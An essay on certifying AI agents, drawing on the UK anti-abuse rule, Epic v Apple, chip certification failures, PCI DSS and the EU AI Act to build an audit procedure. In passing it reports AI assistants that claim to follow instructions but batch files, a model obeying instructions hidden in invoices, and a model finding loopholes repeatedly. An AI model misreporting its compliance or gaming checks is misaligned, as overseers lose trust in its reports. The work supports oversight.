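
### The UK's double reasonableness test

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, applies when a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. The arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law. Under this "double reasonableness" test, a judge who considers an arrangement unreasonable must still let it stand if a reasonable person could defend it.

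The statute lists what the judge should consider, including whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the scheme uses contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If the tax authority has accepted a practice, that counts in the taxpayer's favour.

The tax authority has to prove that the arrangement is abusive and that its proposed correction is just and reasonable. It must first ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion, which a court must take into account but doesn't have to follow. In an early case from 2017, a company rewarded staff with gold bullion, which they quickly sold for cash. The scheme also left them owing a debt to an employee trust, and this debt was supposed to cancel out the taxable benefit. The panel did not consider this a reasonable course of action.

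### Epic v Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple took a commission of up to 30 per cent on digital purchases inside apps and did not let developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay. In 2021, a federal judge in California ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led customers elsewhere. According to a Federalist Society case summary, the injunction was 75 words long and did not mention commissions.

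According to the appeal court's opinion, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), Apple considered two ways to respond. Under the first, it would charge no commission but tightly restrict the links. Under the second, it would lift most of the restrictions and charge a 27 per cent commission. Apple combined the second plan's commission with the first plan's restrictions.

A developer paid Apple $30 on a $100 purchase through Apple's own system and $27 on the same purchase through a link. The developer also had to process the linked payment, which Apple knew would cost more than $3. The judge found no evidence that any developer had chosen to pay the 27 per cent. Apple also made customers who followed a link go through a warning screen, and its staff chose the phrase "external website" for the screen because it "sounds scary".

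In April 2025, the judge held Apple in civil contempt, which means disobeying a specific and definite court order by failing to take all reasonable steps to comply. Epic had to establish this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. In December, the appeal court upheld the finding, using two different routes:

- **Breaking the letter:** Apple's "plain button" had to match the page behind it, so it was invisible, and the court ruled that this was not a button at all. Apple also limited developers to five templates, which did not allow for "other calls to action".
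- **Breaking the spirit:** For the other link restrictions, the court assumed that Apple had kept to the letter. It held that an injunction also contains an "implicit command to refrain from action designed to defeat it", and that the restrictions broke this command.

The commission falls somewhere between the two. The court noted that "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder", so a commission high enough to deter every developer could count as prohibiting links.

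A company can avoid contempt if it acted in good faith on a reasonable interpretation of the order. The court found that Apple had interpreted the order unreasonably and acted in bad faith. Apple said its restrictions protected users' privacy and security, but it allowed developers to use links that carried personal information for other purposes.

The appeal court rejected part of the punishment, the first judge's permanent ban on all commissions on these purchases. It said that the ban went too far, because the injunction barred only prohibitive commissions and Apple had to be able to end its contempt by complying. Apple has since proposed a 15 per cent commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

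In June, the Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* whether a party can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text does not address the conduct. It will hear argument on 11 January 2027 (Supreme Court, 2026).

The US government has taken a position between the two companies. It supports Apple on the commission (Mendes, 2026, *DoJ urges SCOTUS to reverse contempt ruling over App Store commission*). According to a Chinese report on the same brief, it wants the finding on buttons upheld, because the injunction named them, and wants the lower courts to reconsider the remaining restrictions (IT之家, 2026, *美国司法部发声支持苹果部分主张*). Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia support Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

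The button example shows why auditors benefit from rereading a requirement before arguing about its purpose. A design that seems to comply literally may actually violate the wording.

However, an auditor can't establish bad faith the way the judge did. The judge heard twelve witnesses over nine days and ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents on the decision. An auditor usually has no such powers and a few weeks at most, so they have to base a verdict on what the control does and how the vendor designed it. Intention can be supporting evidence where documents reveal it.

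### The fair notice objection

Apple argues that a court should punish only conduct that an order clearly forbids. In its reply to Epic, Apple (2026) stresses that the injunction barred specific conduct and did not mention commissions. AEI, an American think tank, similarly says that most federal appeals courts limit contempt to violations of clear text, which leaves little doubt that the party knew it was breaking the order.

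Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports that Epic replied in November that this standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", because each time a court banned one scheme, the company could adopt another that the new order did not mention. Smith makes the same argument in the appeal court's opinion, and adds that a company taking a calculated risk can't complain if any uncertainty in the order counts against it.

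Both sides have a point, but the objection is stronger against an auditor than against a court. The judge who found Apple in contempt had written the injunction herself. An auditor interprets a text written by a committee that may never have agreed on its purpose. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, so members can accept a sentence for different reasons. One may want agents to keep logs so that customers can investigate accidents, while another wants the logs to settle bills.

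Even the injunction's purpose was open to argument. Apple had originally broken California law by keeping customers from learning about other ways to pay, and a commission does not in itself hide anything from customers. The appeal court answered that customers can't learn about an alternative that no developer offers because the commission is too high. It relied on the same purpose when it refused to ban commissions altogether. An auditor who uses a purpose to fail a vendor should likewise accept the limits that purpose places on the verdict.

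There are several ways to give vendors fairer notice:

- **Published interpretations:** These help the next vendor but not the one whose case prompted the interpretation. The scheme can give that first vendor an observation and a deadline, and fail later vendors for the same design.
- **Advance rulings:** Vendors could ask for these before building a control, as gatekeepers can under the Digital Markets Act, but tax authorities are wary of them. The US tax authority won't rule in advance on whether a transaction has economic substance, and the UK has no clearance procedure for its anti-abuse rule. Applicants could use such rulings to find out exactly how far they can go. A certification scheme can reduce that risk by making a ruling lapse if the design changes or the control turns out not to work.
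- **Graded findings:** Auditors of management systems already separate major failures from minor ones, and can record a concern that is not a failure. A doubtful case then doesn't have to end in either a clean certificate or none.
- **Penalties only for clear cases:** The US penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, but 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. A scheme could likewise be more lenient with vendors that point out a questionable design themselves.

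None of these helps much when the committee members wanted different things. In that case, the auditor should not choose a purpose for them.

### How people judge letter and spirit

Stephen Garcia, Patricia Chen and Matthew Gordon (2014) asked laypeople how culpable someone was after breaking the letter of a law, its spirit or both. Both letter and spirit affected the answers. Participants could blame someone who had stayed within the law's wording, and they were more forgiving of someone who broke the wording without defeating the law's purpose.

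Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) asked people in 15 countries whether someone had broken a rule. People mostly followed the rule's text, though how strongly varied between countries. Legal experts followed the text more closely than laypeople because they were better at setting aside whether they thought the act was wrong.

These results are compatible, because people can think a vendor did not break a rule and still blame it for what it did. An auditor should therefore keep the two judgements separate, especially when a vendor's behaviour is irritating.

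Hannikainen and colleagues also ran a game in which two players had to give the same answer about a rule without talking to each other. The incentive to match pushed them towards the literal meaning, since each could expect the other to see it. Auditors at competing firms who are afraid of contradicting each other and can't discuss cases will probably follow the wording too, even if most of them privately think a control is useless.

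### How well people agree about AI conduct

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) is sometimes taken as evidence that people can't agree on whether an AI system has complied. Shin studied AI assistants that were told how to do a task, such as opening each of fifty files individually. An assistant might agree and then process all of them in a single batch. Ten non-experts classified 29 matched pairs of sessions, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, is usually quoted as 0.130.

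Shin excluded one of the ten raters from that figure because that person had information about the assistants' tool use. With all ten included, kappa was 0.074.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. To calculate it:

1. For each item, count the pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Nine raters form 36 pairs. If five choose one answer, three another and one a third, 10 + 3 = 13 pairs agree, or 36 per cent.
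2. Average this share over all items to get the observed agreement.
3. Work out the agreement expected by chance from how often the raters used each answer overall. With three equally common answers, it is one third.
4. Subtract chance agreement from observed agreement, and divide the result by 1 minus chance agreement.

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. With three equally common answers, a kappa of 0.130 means two raters agree about 42 per cent of the time instead of 33.

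Kappa can also be low when nearly everything passes. Suppose auditors pass 95 per cent of vendors, and any two auditors agree on 92 per cent. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.16. A certification scheme should therefore report both kappa and how often its auditors agree on the failures.

Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. The assistant had complied in 15 of the items, but the majority of the nine raters recognised none of these as compliant. Random guessing would usually do better. The raters may have shared a suspicion of what the assistants said.

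Auditors can learn little from the study about disputes over letter and spirit, because the raters' main problem was missing evidence. The raters saw only what the assistants wrote, and the fact they needed was in the log of tool calls. Software that scored those logs agreed well with a human reference, with a kappa above 0.80 and accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Giving auditors better evidence is easier than teaching them to agree about purposes.

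### AI judges and their errors

In preliminary results from the same study, six AI models that read the text averaged between 40 and 53 per cent correct, and the best reached 60, compared with about 33 for guessing among three answers. Shin argues from information theory that no reader, human or AI, can reliably detect the gap from text alone. The argument applies only to behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, and the models' scores suggest that the text contained some traces.

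AI judges do better when they have the relevant facts, as SocioHack's judge did when it matched 93 of 100 human labels. But they also make errors unrelated to missing facts. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4, now long out of date, chose the same answer both times in only 65 per cent of cases. An auditor who uses an AI judge should test the current model for this error by presenting each case in both orders.

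An AI judge may also mistake common practice for reasonable practice, which would be particularly damaging in an audit. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which human jurors and language models, when judging negligence, both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. If every vendor keeps equally useless logs, an AI judge asked whether one vendor's logs are "reasonable" may say yes because they are normal.

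It is therefore better to give the AI judge narrow factual questions, such as whether an entry identifies the account the agent changed. An auditor can check the answers against a sample marked by hand and make the final judgement.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below starts once the auditor has reread the requirement and confirmed that the vendor meets its wording.

1. **State the purpose in one sentence.** The auditor looks first at the text, including its definitions and any purpose clause, and then at the drafting record, such as public drafts and the committee's replies to comments. If the sources support two purposes, the auditor writes down both.
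2. **State the harm that the requirement targets.** This means naming who would suffer and how.
3. **Ask whether the control reduces that harm.** The auditor should measure this if possible.
4. **Ask whether the design makes sense apart from passing.** As in the tax cases, contrived steps are a warning sign. So is an explanation that the vendor's other conduct contradicts.
5. **Choose a verdict.**

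| Does the control reduce the harm? | The design makes sense apart from passing | The design only helps the vendor pass |
|---|---|---|
| Largely | Conform | Conform |
| Partly | Conform with an observation | Fail |
| Hardly at all | Fail | Fail |

The top row protects vendors with odd but effective controls. Under the bottom row, a control that does nothing fails even if the vendor acted in good faith, although good faith should affect how the scheme treats the vendor afterwards.

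An auditor can give a failing verdict from the table only if three conditions are met. The requirement's wording must allow the auditor's reading. If the requirement has two plausible purposes, the control must fail under both. A second auditor, who hasn't seen the first one's conclusion, must also find that no competent auditor could reasonably accept the control. If any condition isn't met, the most severe verdict allowed is "conform with an observation".

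This will let some bad controls through, at least until the standards body clarifies the text, but fair notice requires accepting that. The observation should describe the problem plainly so that customers can decide whether to accept it.

### A log that can't show what the agent did

A hypothetical standard says, "The vendor shall keep a log of every action the agent takes for twelve months." A vendor sells an IT helpdesk agent that resets passwords and gives staff access to company systems. The agent's log has a line for every action, such as "14:02, access tool, success", and the vendor keeps each line for a year.

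A former contractor then downloads customer files through an account that the agent should never have opened. The company searches the log and finds 340 identical lines for that week. None of them shows whose access the agent changed, to which system or at whose request.

The standard's introduction says that logs exist "to establish what the agent did". During drafting, a vendor asked the committee to require only a daily total of actions, and the committee refused because investigators need to follow the sequence. Both sources indicate the same purpose, and the standard's wording is compatible with it, since a line that doesn't identify an action is arguably not a log of that action.

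**Harm.** A customer that can't trace a wrongful change can't reverse it or warn the people affected.

To test the log's effect, the auditor picks 20 past changes at random from the company's staff directory, which the vendor does not control. An engineer who hasn't seen the directory gets only the log and has to work out what the agent changed, for whom and at whose request. The engineer succeeds with one change, which was the only one made that day and which the requester remembered. The log therefore hardly reduces the harm.

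**Design.** The vendor says it leaves out names to protect employees' privacy. That would be a good reason, but the vendor keeps the same names for two years in a database it uses to improve its product. Apple's privacy argument failed for much the same reason.

**Verdict.** A second auditor reads the evidence separately and also finds the log indefensible, so the vendor fails.

Other logs could lead to different verdicts under the same requirement:

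| Log | Changes reconstructed | Reason for the design | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces names with codes, and the customer holds the key. | 20 of 20 | It protects employees' privacy. | Conform |
| It records full details but lists sub-agents' actions under the main agent's name. | 13 of 20 | The vendor's older software can't separate them, and a replacement is due in March. | Conform with an observation |
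| It has the same gap because the vendor switched off the labels that identify sub-agents. | 13 of 20 | The labels would have shown the auditor that sub-agents were using forbidden permissions. | Fail |

The last two logs are equally useful to an investigator and differ only in the reason for the gap. A sample of 20 changes is large enough to distinguish a log that reveals one change from a log that reveals 13, but an auditor who has to decide between 13 and 16 should test more.

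If the standard had required "a log showing the time, tool and result of each action", the first vendor would have recorded exactly what the committee listed. The auditor could then record only an observation, and should tell the standards body that its list leaves out information investigators need.

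## Acting after the certificate is issued

An auditor's verdict describes an agent as it was during the audit. A month later, the vendor may switch the agent to another model, or a customer may lose money even though the agent still meets every requirement. The people who run the certification scheme then have to work out whether the vendor, the certificate or the standard needs correcting.

### Two flaws in certified chips

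Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. Many of these chips had already passed high-level Common Criteria evaluations when researchers found two serious flaws in them.

The first, known as ROCA, affected RSA keys. Each public key, which anyone may see, has a matching private key, which can sign documents and which only the owner should have. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) explain in *ROCA* that Infineon's software generated keys with a pattern that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. For a common key length, this took at most about $40,000 of rented computing and no access to the card. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012. The researchers found it by studying the statistics of many keys from the cards. An evaluation laboratory could in principle have done the same.

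The researchers told Infineon about the problem in February 2017 and the public in October. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), Estonia had 800,000 affected identity cards and learned of the problem from the researchers after the official warning channels and the vendors failed to alert it.

Part of the difficulty was tracing the ROCA flaw from one certificate to another. A memo sent to EU governments in June had named two vulnerable products. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same software library, so following the references from those two products did not lead to the card. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a tool that reads public certification documents. The tool linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred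 to them.

The second flaw lasted longer, going unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time an Infineon chip took over one step of signing revealed information about a secret number. An attacker with expensive equipment and a few minutes' physical access could use this to copy a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in.

Neither account accuses Infineon of gaming its evaluations. These look like honest failures, in which the chips passed evaluation but did not protect the secrets stored on them. Eighty evaluations also gave much less assurance than one might expect, because laboratories that share a blind spot will keep missing the same flaw.

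After EUCLEAK, Germany's certification body, the BSI, issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The BSI was still analysing other products and relied on manufacturers to tell customers about updates. Most affected chips could not be updated. Yubico said it would consider replacements case by case, but early reports in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* suggested that it was turning down requests from individuals.

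Janovsky and colleagues found some value in certification. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe known vulnerabilities, but nearly as many of them. They were more critical of how vendors handled flaws after certification. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was certified. Other vendors dismissed flaws as out of scope and gave their reasons only in confidential reports.

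Agents share components, so a fault in one model could affect hundreds of certified products. A certification scheme should keep a searchable register of the model version, tools and main software libraries in each certified product. If a model is found to follow instructions hidden in invoices, the scheme can contact every affected vendor the same day.

### Why no breached firm was ever compliant

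The payment card industry has defended its standard, PCI DSS, in a way that makes it very hard for a breach to count as evidence against the standard. In March 2009, Visa's Ellen Richey said that nobody had yet found a breached firm to be "in compliance with PCI DSS at the time of a breach", as CU Times (2009) reported. Later that month, the head of the PCI Security Standards Council told Congress much the same, and added that a firm could fall out of compliance almost immediately after passing its assessment.

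The record of that hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), reports that the grocery chain Hannaford received its certification on 28 February 2008, a day after learning that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Visa removed two payment processors, Heartland and RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies after they were breached.

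The claim is hard to disprove because a compliant firm has to meet every requirement at every moment. After a breach, investigators search for a gap, and among hundreds of requirements they will usually find one. The firm then counts as non-compliant, so its breach is not evidence against PCI DSS.

Figures from Verizon, which investigates card breaches, seem to support the industry. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the firms in nearly 300 breaches between 2010 and 2016 was fully compliant when it was breached. In Verizon's ordinary assessments, the share of fully compliant firms rose from 11 per cent in 2012 to 55 per cent in 2016. If compliance made no difference, some of the breached firms would probably have been compliant.

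But investigators probably look harder after a breach. Suppose a standard has 250 requirements, and an ordinary assessor has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a lapse in each, independently of the others. About 47 per cent of firms would pass. If investigators have a 2.5 per cent chance per requirement after a breach, fewer than one firm in 500 would pass, and there would be a 59 per cent chance that all of 300 breached firms would fail. Verizon's result could therefore occur even if compliance gave no protection.

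Visa made the stronger claim at the hearing that the gaps it found had been major contributors to the breaches. That would be good evidence for the standard if someone independent confirmed it. However, Heartland told a Senate committee that industry guidelines did not require firms to encrypt card data in transit while a payment was being authorised. Heartland had an interest in blaming the guidelines, but if attackers exploited that omission, the standard needed changing whether or not Heartland had also broken another requirement.

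A finding of non-compliance can also determine who pays. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* explains that Visa can charge the bank responsible for a non-compliant merchant. Visa may waive the charge if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance up to and during the breach, so it accepts, at least in writing, that a compliant firm can be breached. The retailer Genesco sued Visa after a finding of non-compliance, arguing that Visa had no reasonable basis for it, according to Out-Law News.

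An agent scheme can avoid this trap by asking separately, after each incident, whether the vendor broke a requirement and whether meeting every requirement would have prevented the harm. Someone who neither wrote the standard nor stands to collect a penalty should answer both questions. The scheme should also run the same investigation on a few randomly chosen vendors that have had no incident. If nine in ten of them have gaps too, finding a gap at the vendor that lost money does little to explain the loss.

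### What EU authorities can do about a compliant system

EU law does not assume that a compliant product is safe. Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants meets every requirement of the AI Act, but gives low scores to people who use screen readers because their forms arrive with unusual formatting. Article 82 of the Act provides for such cases:

1. The national authority that polices products evaluates the system and consults the body that protects fundamental rights.
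2. If the system complies but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority orders the company responsible to remove that risk and can set a deadline.
3. The company corrects all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU.
4. The country informs the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission consults those involved and decides whether the order was justified.

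This largely answers the fair notice objection. The authority can make the company fix the system without stretching the wording of a requirement or accusing the company of breaking it, and the company isn't punished for following the rules. A private scheme could write the same power into its contracts. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't help a customer of the invoice agent.

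An order under Article 82 leaves the standard unchanged, so another company could build the same fault into its own agent and claim the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that such a company can cite the standard instead of defending its own method in detail. An annex matches the standard's requirements to provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check that they correspond. If the annex is vague, the presumption is weaker and litigation is more likely.

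A government that thinks a harmonised standard falls short of the law can make a formal objection under Regulation 1025/2012:

1. A member state or the European Parliament sends the Commission a detailed explanation of the shortcoming.
2. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives or other experts.
3. It decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. If it has not yet published the reference, it can refuse to do so.
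4. It informs the standards body and can ask for a revision.

Withdrawing the reference ends the presumption that products comply, so companies have to show compliance in some other way, but it doesn't ban existing products. In 2015, the Commission instead restricted a standard on earth-moving machinery, after an objection that the standard's test of the driver's field of view did not ensure adequate visibility. Manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard, but passing that test no longer created a presumption that drivers could see well enough.

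The AI Act's standards are still being completed. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, finished its public enquiry in January 2026. To save time, the standards bodies let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, but comments on the human oversight draft did not close until 7 October. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, so a vendor that advertises conformity with prEN 18286 gets no legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

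The deadlines for high-risk systems have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until these deadlines, authorities will rarely have reason to use Article 82.

### Which changes should trigger reassessment

Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) acknowledges that the European Common Criteria certificates of the time did not guarantee that a product would stay compliant. The problem is worse for agents, because a vendor can edit an agent's prompt in a minute.

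Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A provider could exploit the first part of this definition by planning for "periodic model improvements" and then replacing the whole model. A standard should therefore require the plan to state the limits of each change and the test it must pass.

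Bisconti and Galisai recommend that providers decide in advance which changes lead to a new evaluation. For the invoice agent, the rule might look like this:

| Change | What the vendor or auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests of the agent's behaviour |
| Edited system prompt | A short automated set of tests, or all of them if the edit concerns payments or approval |
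| New tool, permission or sub-agent | The check that every high-risk action has an approval gate, plus tests of what the agent can now do |
| Redesigned approval screen, or more approvals per clerk | The planted invoices |
| Higher approval threshold | The risk assessment and a sample of the payments that now skip approval |
| No known change, but the agent behaves differently | An investigation, followed by the tests it points to |

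The last row covers drift, for example when an agent's memory makes it trust a supplier more each month. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the AI Act.

The vendor should compare each new version with the one the auditor assessed, not with the previous version. Otherwise, twenty small edits could produce a very different agent without any of them triggering a test.

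Full reassessment after every change would be too expensive. At the invented price of $20,000 per audit used earlier, a vendor that changes its model monthly would pay $240,000 a year. One annual audit, with two extra rounds of planted invoices at $10,000 each and twelve automated tests at $500 each, would cost $46,000.

AIUC-1's quarterly tests can catch harmful changes that a vendor doesn't notice or declare. If such a change is equally likely on any day, it will go untested for an average of six weeks, compared with six months under annual testing. A customer that makes 1,000 large payments a month would make about 1,500 in that time instead of 6,000. But the tests don't cover the clerks, and a vendor that knows the test date can restore the old version for the day.

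### Learning from incidents and withdrawing certificates

Incident reports can show that a requirement is too weak, but only if the scheme knows how often the danger arose. Suppose customers of certified vendors report paying 12 forged invoices in a year, and every vendor had shown that its clerks stop 95 per cent of planted forgeries. If the customers received 240 forgeries, the 12 losses are the 5 per cent that the requirement allows, and the scheme has to decide whether 95 per cent is enough. If they received only 40, the clerks missed 30 per cent, so the planted forgeries were probably too easy to spot.

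Vendors that look carefully for incidents will report more of them. Withdrawing certificates from the vendors with the most reports would give the others a reason to stop looking. Certification schemes should punish concealed incidents more severely than honestly reported ones, and compare vendors' reports with customer complaints.

A scheme needs milder options than withdrawal, such as suspending a certificate or removing one tool from its scope. Visa sensibly took Heartland and RBS WorldPay off its list until they passed a new assessment, but did not penalise merchants that kept using them. Sudden removal can also leave customers worse off. Roche advised people to keep using their vulnerable YubiKeys because the keys still protected them from fake login pages, a much more common threat.

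When a certificate ends early, the scheme should publish the reason. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and the public records did not explain why. A customer needs to know whether the vendor stopped selling the product or the auditor found that it pays forged invoices.

If vendors pay separately for each reassessment, they have a reason to call every change minor. An annual fee that includes a fixed number of reassessments would weaken that incentive. A vendor should pay to correct its own breach, but when a conforming agent causes harm because the requirement was wrong, it is fairer for the scheme to fund the extra tests from all vendors' fees. Customers' losses are a matter for contracts and insurance, and a vendor should not avoid liability for them by producing a certificate.

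### How often to revise the standard

At the 2009 hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman complained that PCI DSS changed only every two years while attackers changed constantly. AIUC-1 changes every quarter. Frequent revision closes loopholes sooner, but every vendor has to read the new text and perhaps rebuild a control that already worked.

Suppose a revision costs each of 60 vendors $15,000, or $900,000 in total, and a typical new loophole costs customers $200,000 a month until a revision closes it. On average, a loophole stays open for six months under annual revision and six weeks under quarterly revision, so quarterly revision saves $900,000 per loophole. The three extra revisions cost $2.7 million a year, so they pay for themselves only if at least three such loopholes appear each year. Scheme operators also can't assume that revisions will eventually become unnecessary, since SocioHack's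 model kept finding loopholes after dozens of patches.

A scheme can avoid much of this cost by keeping the 95 per cent requirement unchanged for two years while auditors plant new kinds of forged invoice every quarter. A vendor whose clerks really check payments would have little to change. If a loophole is too dangerous to leave open that long, the scheme could issue an urgent amendment with a short deadline.
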